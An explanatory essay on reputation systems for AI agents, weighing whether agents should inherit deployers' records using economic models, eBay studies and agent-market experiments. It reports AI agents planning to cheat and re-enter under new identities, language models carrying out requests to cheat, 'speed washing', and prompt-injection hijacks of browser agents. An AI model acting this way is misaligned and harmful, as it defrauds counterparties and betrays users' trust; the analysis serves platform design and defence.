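# Should AI agents inherit the online reputation of the people who deploy them?

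## Agents, deployers and identities that cost nothing to replace

An online reputation system records an account's past conduct so that strangers can check it before dealing with the account holder. The best-known example is on the auction site eBay, where buyers rate sellers after a sale and anyone can read the ratings. Most people who trade on such sites will never deal with each other again. In one five-month sample of eBay trades, 89% of buyer-seller pairs did business exactly once (Dellarocas, 2003, *The Digitization of Word of Mouth*). These systems developed around people and firms, but AI agents now hold accounts too, and a platform has to decide whose history should count when an agent tries to sell something, post, or contribute code.

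An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions online with little step-by-step human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with the available tools, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. The deployer, which many sources call the "principal" or "operator", is the person or organisation that sets the agent running. One deployer can run many agents, and thousands of deployers can run copies of the same product. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes an agent from an agent instance, which is the copy working for one user, with its own tools, memory and history of interactions. Two instances of one product can behave differently and have different people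 behind them, so a rating of the whole product would reveal little about any one instance.

Agents are not legal persons, as Chan and colleagues point out, so any claim for damages must be made against a person or a company. Finding that party can be hard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), an account of a workshop with lawyers, officials and technologists, warns of a "traceability crisis" because current login and logging practices presume an identifiable human behind every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for identifiers that show which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Traceability does not settle whether agents should inherit their deployers' reputations, because a platform could trace every agent to its deployer and still keep their reputations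 separate.

### The two jobs of a record

A record is the stored history of conduct and ratings attached to an identity. Others use it to decide how far to trust that identity. Strangers learn from the record what sort of party they face, and a party that behaves badly loses future business because of it. Tadelis, in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, matches the first function to the problem of hidden information (the buyer cannot tell an honest seller from an opportunist) and the second to hidden action (the seller can cheat after the buyer has paid).

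His worked example concerns a parcel, but the figures also fit a data service. Suppose a deployer runs an agent that sells freight prices. A buyer pays $15 in advance for a data set they value at $25, and collecting honest data costs the seller $5. An honest sale leaves each side $10 better off. If the seller sends junk, the seller gains $15 and the buyer loses $15. An opportunist cheats in a one-time sale, so a buyer who puts the chance of honesty at p should pay only if 10p − 15(1 − p) ≥ 0, that is, if p is at least 0.6.

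With a second month and a public record, and p still above 0.6, an opportunist who cheats in the first month collects $15 and then nothing, because the next buyer reads about it. One who delivers first and cheats later collects 10 + 15δ, where δ is the present value of a dollar earned next month. Delivering first pays better whenever δ is above one third. The buyer gains too. Even if every opportunist cheated in the first month, the risk would be worth taking for a patient buyer at p of about 0.43 (three sevenths), because the buyer could purchase again from a seller who proved honest.

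In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) tracked eBay sellers and found that a seller's weekly sales went from growing at 5% to shrinking at 8% after the first negative rating. Later negative ratings had much less effect. The general size of the penalty is less clear. Dellarocas surveyed fourteen studies of eBay feedback and found that ratings seemed to affect both prices and the chance of a sale, but the studies often disagreed about which ratings mattered.

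When a human seller earns a bad rating, the person who loses income is also the person who will deliver well or badly next time. With an agent, the deployer can lose the income while the next delivery depends on the software. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) concludes that reputation cannot govern agents at all, because an agent's model, instructions, tools and memory can each change while its name stays the same. The paper also argues that an agent learns nothing lasting from a bad rating, since the model's internal weights are fixed while it is in use.

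That seems too strong a claim about punishment, at least while the software is chosen by someone who wants to keep earning money. Hu and colleagues themselves accept that penalties can reach the operators of today's commercial services. They expect this to fail as agents delegate to other agents, and to fail completely for agents that nobody operates.

### Starting again, and being several people at once

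In the calculation above, the data seller keeps its name. Now suppose the deployer can open a new account in a minute. The agent sells junk in the first month, drops the account, and returns in the second month under another name. If buyers trust the new name as they trusted the old one, the deployer collects 15 + 15δ, compared with 10 + 15δ if the agent delivers honestly the first time. Cheating now earns $5 more, minus the price of the account, at any value of δ. Dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one is called whitewashing.

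A new account costs little. Friedman and Resnick (1999) observed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that changing identity on the internet may take only a few keystrokes. Many platforms have since required a phone number, but a University of Cambridge analysis of the market in fake accounts found that passing the text-message check cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom over the year to July 2025. At the American price, the freight-data seller spends 26 cents to save five dollars. The same check cost $4.93 in Japan, which the analysis attributes to SIM prices and photo-identity rules, so the cost of a new name depends partly on policy.

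If sellers often whitewash, meaning they escape a bad reputation by taking a new name, buyers will soon stop trusting new names. They will treat newcomers worse until those newcomers have earned trust, and Friedman and Resnick proved that, under their assumptions, no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation. It is harder to establish how often sellers whitewash. In an earlier version of their eBay study, Cabral and Hortacsu predicted that sellers with worse records would be more likely to leave "and possibly re-enter under a new identity". Their evidence broadly fitted the model, but a seller who leaves may simply have given up.

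A deployer can also use several easily created accounts at once to fake a good reputation. Suppose the deployer of the freight-data agent opens four accounts and uses three of them to report excellent dealings with the fourth. A buyer who checks the fourth account sees three satisfied customers and no sign that one person controls all four accounts. Each account is a sybil, meaning one of several identities that one party secretly controls and presents as independent. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that in a network without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. Distrusting new accounts does not help much, because a patient deployer can wait until all four are old.

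Accounts are sybils only if their common owner is hidden, so a firm that openly runs ten agents has none. *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz's account of an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, reports that the site had 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners. That is about 88 agents per owner, and anyone could have registered millions more with a simple program. People may have honest reasons to run many agents, so the ratio does not prove deceit. But a reader who counted each agent agreeing with a post as a separate person could overestimate the number of people who agreed by a factor of nearly a hundred.

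### Three designs and the choices inside them

A platform that admits agents can give them an inherited record, which means that an agent uses its deployer's record and the platform adds the agent's conduct to it. If the freight-data deployer has ten years of good ratings as a consultant, the agent starts with all of them, and if it delivers junk data, the deployer's ratings fall.

An agent with a separate record has its own identity and starts with no history, and its record doesn't affect the deployer's. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents and their ratings on the Ethereum blockchain, allows such records.

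Or the platform can treat agents as sybils. Because it does not know who runs which account, it assumes that any group of unlinked accounts may belong to one party and gives the group no more weight than it would give one party. The three accounts that praised the freight-data agent would together count as one voice at most, and perhaps not at all.

A linked record combines these. Each agent has its own history, but the platform tracks which agents share a deployer and can pass credit or blame between them.

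Whether an agent should inherit its deployer's reputation involves three decisions: whether the deployer's good reputation benefits the agent, whether the agent's misconduct counts against the deployer, and whether all of one deployer's agents are counted together. A platform can decide each one separately. If agents receive credit from their deployers but deployers receive no blame from their agents, the freight-data deployer can launch one disposable agent after another, each trusted from its first day because of the consultant's ratings, and abandon each one after it has cheated. This is whitewashing in which the new identity doesn't have to start without a reputation. Passing on blame but not credit protects buyers, but a reputable deployer's new agent then has to start without a reputation, like any other new agent. A platform can also count agents together without passing on any ratings,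 for instance by allowing one vote per deployer.

| Design | Deployer's good name lifts the agent? | Agent's misconduct falls on the deployer? | One deployer's agents counted together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited record | Yes | Yes | In ratings, yes; in votes, only if the platform adds a rule |
| Separate record | No | No | No |
| Treated as sybils | No | Not on the deployer's own record; accounts in the suspected group may share it | Yes, by presumption |
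| Linked record | As far as the platform chooses | As far as the platform chooses | Yes, if the platform chooses |

Agents that share their deployer's rating may still have separate accounts. Unless the platform checks whether accounts share a deployer, someone with five agents can cast five votes.

### Five tests for a rule

A rule about records should make misconduct costly to the party who decides. In the freight-data case that is the deployer, who picks the model and can swap in a cheaper one. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) compares what an agent could take by cheating once with the future business it would destroy, the cost of getting re-established, and any stake (money deposited in advance and forfeited on proven misconduct). In the paper's model, a better reputation brings more money through the agent's hands, so the rewards for staying honest and for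 cheating both grow.

A reputation score is also meant to help people predict the agent's conduct. Gatta and colleagues separate the level of a reputation from its maturity, since the same high score is weaker evidence after five sales than after five thousand. Hu and colleagues raise a further problem for agents, which is that the software behind the five thousand sales may not be the software making the next one. An inherited score has a related weakness, because ten years of good consulting are some evidence of the deployer's honesty but little evidence of whether an agent launched yesterday can collect freight prices correctly.

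Reid and colleagues argue that manufactured reputations succeed because systems treat the number of endorsing identities as a sign of trust. They propose tying each agent to a verified principal, so that the platform can disregard endorsements that all lead back to one party. Whether one party can gain influence by using many identities matters for votes and discussion posts as much as for sales ratings.

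Defences against bad actors also burden honest newcomers, and a rule should keep that burden tolerable. Friedman and Resnick quote a report about an online support group of some 400 parents of premature babies, who were deceived for months by someone who said she was a 15-year-old girl. Afterwards, members agreed to give a coordinator information to verify that they were parents of premature babies. Many stopped posting, and the suspicion deterred some newcomers. A new deployer with a good agent and no history is in much the same position as those newcomers.

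The last test is how much privacy people lose. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) reports that the industry treats "no anonymous agents" as a baseline, with leading vendors binding every agent to a verified person or organisation, and questions whether accountability requires giving up that much privacy. Chan and colleagues note that an agent can be linked to an identity without publishing it. A third party could hold the name and release it only for legal action. A platform could also ask for a personhood credential instead of a name. This credential proves that an account belongs to a real person who holds only one such credential, without revealing who they are. Friedman and Resnick give the example of support forums for people with AIDS, which could not function without some guarantee of anonymity. Someone who sends an agent to ask questions on such a forum loses far more privacy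 if the account displays their name than if only a court can order its release.

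## How much a bad record must cost its owner

In the freight-data example, the deployer could ruin a name, buy another for 26 cents and cheat again. A record deters this only if losing it costs the deployer more than the cheating brings in. But most ways of raising that cost also make it more expensive for honest newcomers to acquire a name.

### What newcomers pay when names are free

Friedman and Resnick worked out how much honest newcomers have to give up, using a game that a large population plays over many periods. In each period the players meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing. If only one player defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each period a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them, so the average player stays for 1/α periods. Everyone can look up what each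 name has done, but players can change their names for free, and a player with a new name looks like a newcomer. Players also make occasional mistakes, such as hitting the wrong key.

If names were permanent, cooperation would be easy to sustain. Players could cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who behaved properly last time, and defect against anyone who had not. A cheater would then gain 1 but lose 2 in the next period. If players can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer, and everyone will cooperate with them again.

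A community could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single defection. In theory this works because defectors can't escape the punishment by changing names, but one wrong keystroke would end all cooperation for good. Temporary shutdowns don't help in a large population either, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

The arrangement that survives mistakes makes newcomers pay dues, meaning that they accept poor treatment before others trust them. In a fraction q of periods, established players collect dues by defecting against newcomers, who cooperate anyway. A player who cheats gains 1 today and, with probability 1 − α, is still around next period as a newcomer. If dues are collected in that period, the cheater meets an established player with probability 1 − α and gets −1 instead of 1, or meets another newcomer with probability α and gets 1 instead of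 the 2 an established player would get. The expected loss from cheating is therefore (1 − α) × q × (2 − α), and cheating brings no net gain if this is at least 1. When the average player stays for ten periods (α = 0.1), established players have to collect dues about 58% of the time.

Each time an established player takes from a newcomer, the pair gets a total of 1 instead of the 2 they would have got by cooperating. This lowers the average payoff per period from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), which is about 0.95 when α is 0.1. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone) does much better if the population is large, mistakes are rare but do happen, and α is below 0.3. The proof rests on two observations. The first is that established players must do enough better than newcomers, on average, to make a fresh start unattractive.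 The second is that the least wasteful way to create that gap is for established players to take from newcomers, because part of what newcomers lose goes to someone else. Letting newcomers start with small deals and work their way up would waste more.

So free names do not destroy cooperation. They leave, in Friedman and Resnick's words, "quite a lot, but not complete cooperation". Cooperation in their model depends on the public history attached to each name. Anonymous players have no names to look up, so the result is consistent with a much bleaker theorem by Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020). They studied a similar game in which some players never cooperate, and proved that large groups of anonymous players cannot cooperate at all, under a technical assumption about how many never-cooperating players there might be.

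The loss from dues depends on turnover. If the average name lasts only four periods, dues use up about 14% of the possible gains. Markets for agents could easily have turnover that high, since a deployer can replace software whenever a better model comes out.

Dues take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention new eBay sellers who accept lower prices, and traders of playing cards who must mail their card first when the other trader has a better record. A platform could also charge an entry fee, which wastes nothing if the platform returns the money to participants. But everyone would have to pay the same fee, and in one of their examples, losing a dollar matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. With α at 0.1, the fee would have to be about 111 to deter the rich from cheating and coming back, so the poor would stay out, because their entire expected stay is worth at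 most 10 to them.

### When cheating pays for a month

Cheating always gains 1 in that game, but in the model by Gatta and colleagues the gain grows with the agent's reputation. They treat the agent and whoever profits from it as one party, which is the deployer in the terms used here. The model has these parts:

- F is the agent's score, and M is its maturity, meaning how much recent evidence supports the score. Both run from 0 to 1.
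- v(F, M) is the amount of business that customers entrust to the agent in one period. It grows with F and with M, and it is zero if either of them is zero.
- f is the fee that an honest agent earns on each dollar of business.
- θ is the share of the business that a cheating agent can steal.
- κR is the cost of getting back into business afterwards.
- κS is the stake for each dollar of business, which the deployer forfeits by cheating.
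- a is the cost of locking up one dollar of stake for one period, for instance in lost interest.

A deployer who cheats gets (θ − κS)v − κR this period. One who stays honest gets fv − aκSv. Subtracting the second amount from the first shows that cheating brings in more this period if

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0.

The formula omits the cost of doing the work well, which would make honesty look somewhat worse.

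Suppose the freight-data agent now books shipments too, and customers entrust it with $1,000 in a typical month. The deployer earns a 5% fee but could steal half of the money. Starting a new agent costs $10. With no stake, the deployer would make $440 more by cheating than by being honest, which is the $500 stolen minus the $50 fee given up and the $10 for a new agent.

A stake can remove that gain. If each dollar locked up costs the deployer two cents a month, the stake must be at least 0.44/0.98 of the business, or about 45% ($449). A higher cost of starting again would have the same effect. If the deployer would also lose $440 of consulting income once customers learned of the theft, κR would rise from $10 to $450 and the gain would disappear without a stake.

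A platform raises κR in this way when it counts an agent's misconduct against its deployer. But the rule only affects deployers who have something to lose. Someone with no other business on the platform still faces a κR of $10, and is probably the person customers most need protection from.

Gatta and colleagues also assume that a cheat always forfeits the stake. If the platform could prove only half of all thefts, the deployer would expect to lose only half the stake, so the stake in the example would have to be about 92% of the business. The consulting income at risk would have to be $880 instead of $440.

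### Why a good record both disciplines and tempts

The one-month formula leaves out future income. An honest deployer earns $50 this month and keeps a record that will bring in another $50 each month after. A deployer who could gain $440 by cheating this month may therefore do better by staying honest. As long as an honest record is worth more than a fresh start, a stake that removes the one-month gain is larger than it needs to be to deter cheating.

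Let δ again be the present value of a dollar earned next month. Suppose the record stays constant while the agent is honest, there is no stake, and a new name earns almost nothing for a long time. Then staying honest forever is worth fv/(1 − δ), and cheating once is worth θv − κR.

| Value of next month's dollar (δ) | Monthly business | Staying honest | Cheating once | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
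| 0.95 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $490 | −$510 |
| 0.95 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $990 | −$1,010 |
| 0.80 | $1,000 | $250 | $490 | $240 |
| 0.80 | $2,000 | $500 | $990 | $490 |

When a better record doubles the business, honesty becomes more attractive to the patient deployer, but cheating becomes more attractive to the impatient one. Gatta and colleagues proved that, for records that change slowly and with no stake, the dividing line is where θ(1 − δ) equals f. When θ(1 − δ) is greater than f, the share the deployer can steal once is worth more than the fee collected forever, so each extra dollar of business adds to the temptation to cheat. In the example, the line falls at a δ of 0.9.

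The paper links δ to how often clients arrive, and δ is close to 1 when they arrive often. For agents, δ also depends on the deployer's plans. Someone who plans to retire an agent in the spring has little reason to protect its record, even if they care a lot about their own career. This is an argument for letting the agent's conduct affect a record the deployer intends to keep.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer, with θ at 0.7 and f at 0.06. With δ at 0.9, slowly changing records and no stake, agents with little business did best by staying honest, while those with the most did best by cheating. Stakes of no more than 30% of the business eliminated the cheating, although the one-period formula gives a required stake of about 61%. When records could change faster, the simple dividing line stopped working for some combinations of score and maturity. The parameters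 are illustrative, and Gatta and colleagues leave fitting the model to data from real agent markets for later work.

How much of its record an agent keeps after cheating also matters. Gatta and colleagues compared a rule that makes a cheating agent start over with one that lets it keep its name but includes the bad rating in its average. Agents generally benefited from cheating in more situations under the averaging rule.

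When a deployer already has many good ratings, inheriting an agent's bad one hurts the deployer too little. If a consultant has 1,000 good ratings and an agent adds one bad one, the consultant's score is still 99.9%.

### What a stake costs, and whether it works

A stake works even on people who have no reputation, unlike a threat to the deployer's reputation. But it requires someone with the authority to rule that misconduct took place. Friedman and Resnick considered forfeitable bonds and noted that plain entry fees have the advantage of needing no such authority.

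The stake can be smaller if the deployer also values future income. In the freight example with δ at 0.80, a stake of about 27% of the business is enough, compared with 45% under the one-month formula. With δ at 0.95, the deployer has no reason to cheat even without a stake. But a platform rarely knows how patient a deployer is, so it may have to require a larger stake than most deployers need.

That caution costs honest deployers money. A 45% stake costs the freight deployer about $9 a month out of a $50 fee. Gatta and colleagues show that honest agents also put less effort into quality when the stake is larger, because the stake makes extra business less profitable and so weakens the reason to earn the good ratings that would attract it. They conclude that a platform should set the lowest stake that still prevents cheating. Paying interest on the deposit would reduce its cost, as would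 accepting assets that have few other uses. The paper does not analyse the case where the deposit costs more than the fee. Honest work would then lose money, and a larger stake might lead to more cheating.

Some evidence from simulations suggests that AI agents respond to stakes. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to play both sellers and buyers in an artificial market. Buyers learned an item's true quality only after paying. A seller made $4 on an honest high-quality item and $6 by passing off a poor item as a good one. The researchers questioned sellers before they acted. When only ratings restrained them, sellers planned to return under a new identity in 63% of cases. Every seller planned to cheat near the end of the game.

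In another version of the market, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if it proved false. A seller caught lying about a backed item lost $2 on it, so lying earned less than honest high-quality trade if buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims. Sales of misdescribed goods fell from an average of 45.8 to 14.0 per run, even though total sales rose from 357 to 462. Sellers earned more on average, and buyers did better too.

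The same model played the sellers in both versions. Hu and colleagues may be right that an agent learns nothing lasting from a bad rating, but these sellers adjusted to a penalty they could read about in advance. That seems to me more important for a platform.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Lei and colleagues ran each version only five times. When they told sellers that a price war was under way, the deposit made little difference, with 8.0 misdescribed sales per run compared with 9.8 under ratings alone. When sellers could exchange messages and faced some financial pressure, such sales averaged fewer than 10 per run under ratings alone, a bigger drop from 45.8 than the deposit produced. The amount of cheating in these markets therefore depends heavily on things other than the deposit.

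### What a good name was worth on eBay

Applying this to real markets requires knowing how much a record is worth to its owner. Comparing established sellers with new ones gives a poor estimate, because experienced sellers also tend to write better listings and answer questions faster. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem by having one person sell under several names. John Swanson, a postcard dealer and one of the paper's authors, had a net score of more than 2,000 on eBay with a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and prepared 200 matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other under a new one. The matching lots went on sale two weeks apart, and each new account had its own email address and page design so that buyers would not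 notice the experiment.

Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when Swanson sold from his established account, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. He sold 63% of the lots he listed under his old name and 56% of those he listed under the new ones. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 1% discount to a premium of about 19%. Part of the premium may come from loyal customers, since people who had bought from Swanson before made up a larger share of the bidders on his established account.

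Swanson's new accounts were in the same position as a reputable deployer's new agent with a separate record. The same careful dealer ran them, but buyers could not know that and paid less. This discount is a real example of dues. The new accounts collected up to 17 positive ratings each over the twelve weeks, but Resnick and colleagues found no sign that the discount was shrinking.

The premium also limits what the record can deter. A seller who takes $15 for a lot and sends nothing gains at most $15, and can then go on selling under a new name. The seller's main loss is the premium on later sales, and it takes at least a dozen such sales for that loss to outweigh the gain. A dealer like Swanson, who listed dozens of items a week, would make that many sales in about a week. The premium would not deter someone who plans to sell three more lots and leave. Resnick and colleagues did not try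 to work out whether eBay's premium was large enough to keep sellers honest, which they point out would require knowing how much a seller could make by cheating and how many times the seller could cheat before the record was ruined.

A seller may be able to cheat a few buyers without losing sales. In a smaller experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two complaints about each. Swanson then offered 35 more matched pairs of lots, one in each pair from an account with complaints and the other from an account without. The accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and the others sold 16, and the complaints had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. The sample was small, and the complaints came from accounts that had no ratings themselves, so buyers may have taken them less seriously.

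Resnick and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that most buyers never saw the complaints. At the time, eBay showed only the net score next to a listing, and buyers had to click through to find anything negative. They cite Cabral and Hortacsu, who found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003. Customers could miss an agent's misconduct in the same way if a platform recorded it deep in the deployer's history and showed them only the overall score.

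## Letting the agent act on the deployer's record

In the eBay experiment, John Swanson kept his new accounts separate from his established one, and buyers offered less for what he sold through them. If he had sold every lot under the established name, he would have earned the higher price each time, but any of those sales could have damaged his reputation. A deployer who lets an agent use an inherited record accepts the same tradeoff.

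### How an agent borrows a name

The simplest way is for the agent to use the deployer's own account, which needs no help from the platform. For example, Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an agent called the Assistant. A customer who has signed in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find and buy something, and it places the order in the customer's account. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that Perplexity told customers their login details stay on their own devices. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that browser agents use the same links, buttons and forms a person uses, so a website does not have to build anything for them.

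The order then appears in the customer's purchase history alongside those placed by hand. If the Assistant returned half of what it bought, the returns would appear there too. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) describes an earlier Perplexity feature, Buy with Pro, which in late 2024 placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. The agent therefore acted on Perplexity's record instead of the customer's, and Kaba complained that customers could have difficulty returning goods through accounts that were not theirs.

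A more careful method is a delegated credential, which shows the platform that a particular agent is acting for a particular person. That person can limit what the agent may do or withdraw permission without changing a password. Parts of this system already exist. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests under a proposed standard, Web Bot Auth, according to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. If a site receives both the signature and the customer's login, its operator can tell who the customer is and what kind of software is acting. With a borrowed login alone, nobody reading the record can separate what the person did from what the software did.

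### A good name as a deposit

The case for inheritance begins with how hard a good reputation is to replace. In the freight-data example, a new account costs 26 cents, while a record of ten years of good consulting takes ten years to rebuild. If an agent misbehaves while using that record, the damage falls on the person who chose the software, wrote its instructions and can switch it off. The law has long treated human helpers similarly. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the standard American definition of agency, under which an agent acts on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". That control is a large part of why principals answer for what their agents do.

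Economists have studied a similar arrangement called umbrella branding, in which a firm sells different products under one brand. *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (Wernerfelt, 1988) showed that an established brand can act as a bond for a new product's quality. If the new product disappoints buyers, they think worse of the old one too, so a firm that puts its old name on a bad product can expect to lose money on both. Under the right conditions, only firms with good new products will take that risk, so buyers can rely on the name.

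Suppose the freight-data agent has 100 customers this month and would make $5 more from each by sending junk instead of honest data, or $500 in all. Under a disposable name, the deployer can take the $500 and start again. Now suppose the agent sells under the name of the deployer's consulting business, which will bring in profits worth $20,000 over the coming years. If clients heard about the junk, the deployer would lose a tenth of that, or $2,000. With an even chance that they hear, cheating costs the deployer $1,000 on average, which is more than the $500 it brings in. Buyers who know about the consulting business can work this out, so they have some reason to trust the agent before it has sold anything.

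The result depends heavily on how closely clients connect the deployer's two businesses. If they regarded bad freight data as a software problem and took only 1% of their business elsewhere, the expected loss would be $100, and the deployer would do better by cheating. This is probably a realistic worry. Clients who learn that a consultant knowingly sold junk will doubt the consultant's honesty everywhere, but they may not care much if they believe a program malfunctioned, so a dishonest deployer has every reason to blame the software.

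A consultant close to retirement also has less to lose from a damaged reputation. Agents make this more dangerous because they can sell far more under the consultant's name in the last month before retirement than one person could.

### When many people share one name

In umbrella branding, one firm makes the decisions and bears the losses. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1996) studied groups whose members make their own decisions while outsiders see each member's history only imperfectly. Outsiders then judge members partly by what the group has done. A member who behaves badly damages everyone's standing, and new members can suffer for the misconduct of people who left long ago. Once a group has a bad name, its members have less reason to behave well, because outsiders will distrust them anyway.

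Suppose 100 employees run agents under their firm's name and share its profits equally. One employee's agent steals customers' money, which brings that employee $440 and does $1,000 of damage to the name. The employee bears only $10 of the damage and the other 99 bear the remaining $990, so each employee has little reason to protect the shared name. If one person had run all the agents, that person would have borne the full $1,000 and lost $560 overall.

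Inheritance gives much better incentives when a record belongs to one decision-maker. A firm whose employees share a record can partly restore those incentives by tracking which employee launched each agent and passing any penalty on to that employee.

Something similar can happen among strangers who use the same product. According to Kaba, when Amazon first detected Comet's agent in its store in August 2025, it introduced a security measure against Comet as a whole. The measure applied equally to a Comet user with twenty years of blameless shopping and to one who had joined to commit fraud. By choosing the same browser, these users came to share a reputation with people they could neither see nor influence.

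### Honest people with untested software

Even one careful person's record may be weak evidence of a new agent's competence. The freight-data buyer needs at least a 60% chance of getting good data. Suppose the deployer's ten years of ratings persuade the buyer that there is a 95% chance the deployer is honest. The data will be good only if the deployer is honest and the software works, so the software must have at least a 63% chance of working, which the ratings cannot establish. A buyer who treats the ratings as evidence of both honesty and working software will pay too readily.

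The agent's mistakes can also mislead people about the deployer. If the agent's program misreads a table and sends out wrong prices, the consultant's ratings fall, even though their own work may be as good as ever. Future consulting clients would then underestimate them.

An agent can inflate the record as well. Hu and colleagues describe a tactic they call "speed washing", in which an agent rapidly completes many small, low-risk transactions to build a history and then exploits it in one large transaction. With an inherited record, this padding raises the human's score. Suppose a consultant has 40 ratings, four of them bad, for a score of 90%. An agent then makes 960 trivial sales that all earn good ratings. The consultant's score is now 99.6%, although the consulting has not improved, and a client who wants advice on a large contract can no longer see that one consulting job in ten went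 wrong. Ratings that show the type of work and the sums involved would expose the padding.

### Five hundred copies of one good name

Software is easy to copy, so a platform that extends trust to each copy of an agent multiplies the amount at risk. Suppose a platform lets each agent of a well-rated deployer take up to $100 from customers before delivery. A deployer with 500 agents could steal $50,000 while risking only one reputation.

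A deployer's reputation may not be enough to deter theft if the deployer runs many agents. If a ruined record would cost the deployer $5,000 and each agent could steal $100, 49 agents could steal slightly less than the deployer would lose, 50 could steal the same amount, and 500 could steal ten times as much. The record that made the first agent trustworthy therefore gives almost no protection against the five-hundredth, even though the deployer is no less honest.

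If all 500 agents share one $100 allowance, the deployer can steal at most $100 at a time, but an honest deployer with 500 useful agents could hardly do business. A better limit would be based on what the deployer stands to lose. If the deployer's record is worth $5,000, the agents could share an allowance of just under $5,000, or just under $2,500 if the platform catches only half of all thefts. That averages about $10 or $5 per agent, and busy agents could use what idle ones don't.

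The allowance also has to stay tied up until customers have had time to check what they bought. If the platform frees the $100 as soon as an agent delivers, and customers take a day to notice that the data is junk, an agent that fills one $100 order every ten minutes can collect $14,400 before the first complaint. For goods whose faults take weeks to appear, the wait makes even a shared allowance slow and expensive for honest deployers.

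Copies also tend to fail together. If 500 independent agents each had a 1% chance of failing on a given day, about five would fail each day. If they all ran the same program, and it had a flaw that appeared on 1% of days, all 500 would fail at once on three or four days a year and none would fail on the other days. With separate allowances, each of those three or four days would put the whole $50,000 at risk. A deployer who could easily compensate five customers might be unable to compensate 500, and the damage to the deployer's reputation would not repay them.

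### When someone else takes control

An outsider can also misuse an agent's borrowed reputation. The usual method is prompt injection, hiding instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Hu and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent with a good reputation does more harm than one without, because people and other agents act on what it sends them. They cite an attack that used only ordinary queries to plant false memories in agents, with a 98.2% success rate.

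A borrowed login makes this worse, since the agent can do whatever its deployer can do. Kaba quotes press reports from 2025 about Comet. One described CometJacking, an attack that could make the browser's assistant steal the user's data after a single click. In another, the security testers Brave and Guardio found that Comet would open the malicious site linked in an obvious phishing email and ask the user for bank details. Kaba was writing for a company in dispute with Perplexity and had reason to choose damaging examples, and the reports describe Comet as it was in 2025. But any agent that reads untrusted text while signed in to someone's accounts still carries the same underlying risk.

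It is less clear that a hijacking should count against the deployer's record. The deployer chose the software and decided how much access to give it, but only the software's maker can repair the flaw. However, if a platform excused every hijacking, cheats would soon claim that their agents had been hijacked. A reasonable compromise is to stop the agent at once and remove the mark from the deployer's record if logs show that the instructions came from outside. This keeps some pressure on deployers to restrict their agents. The platform would need logs that distinguish the agent's actions from the deployer's, which it cannot get if the agent uses the deployer's login.

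### What people ask for when software does the cheating

Deployers may also behave worse when they delegate work than when they do it themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*. They paid participants more for higher reported die rolls, so overstating a roll paid more. About 95% of people who reported their own rolls were honest. Others had a machine report for them. About three quarters of those who gave it explicit rules, such as which number to report after a two, stayed honest. Fewer than one in five did when they only set a goal somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. People who chose the examples the machine learned from fell in between.

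In further experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human helper or a language model. Human helpers refused more than half of the requests to cheat as much as possible, while the models, which date from 2024 or earlier, carried out most of them. Explicit warnings against cheating on the task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

The participants who cheated most moved a control towards profit and left the rest to the software, without ever having to tell it to lie. Kolt describes a similar commercial case, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The user has not asked for fraud, but the agent might commit it to reach the target. A platform that blamed deployers only for misconduct they had ordered would therefore miss many important cases and reward people for keeping their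 instructions vague. It makes more sense to record what the agent did, whatever its instructions said.

The case for passing blame up to the deployer is also stronger when the helper is a machine rather than a person. A dishonest employer has always had to find an employee willing to go along. If software refuses less often than people do, more of the restraint has to come from the deployer's fear of the consequences.

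The experiments support the view that distance from the act makes people more willing to cheat. An inherited record reduces one kind of distance, because the result appears under the deployer's name. But the experiments don't show that such a record would have made the participants more honest. The participants had no public reputation to lose and were playing for small sums. Someone would need to run the die-roll task with lasting, public records to find out how much they help.

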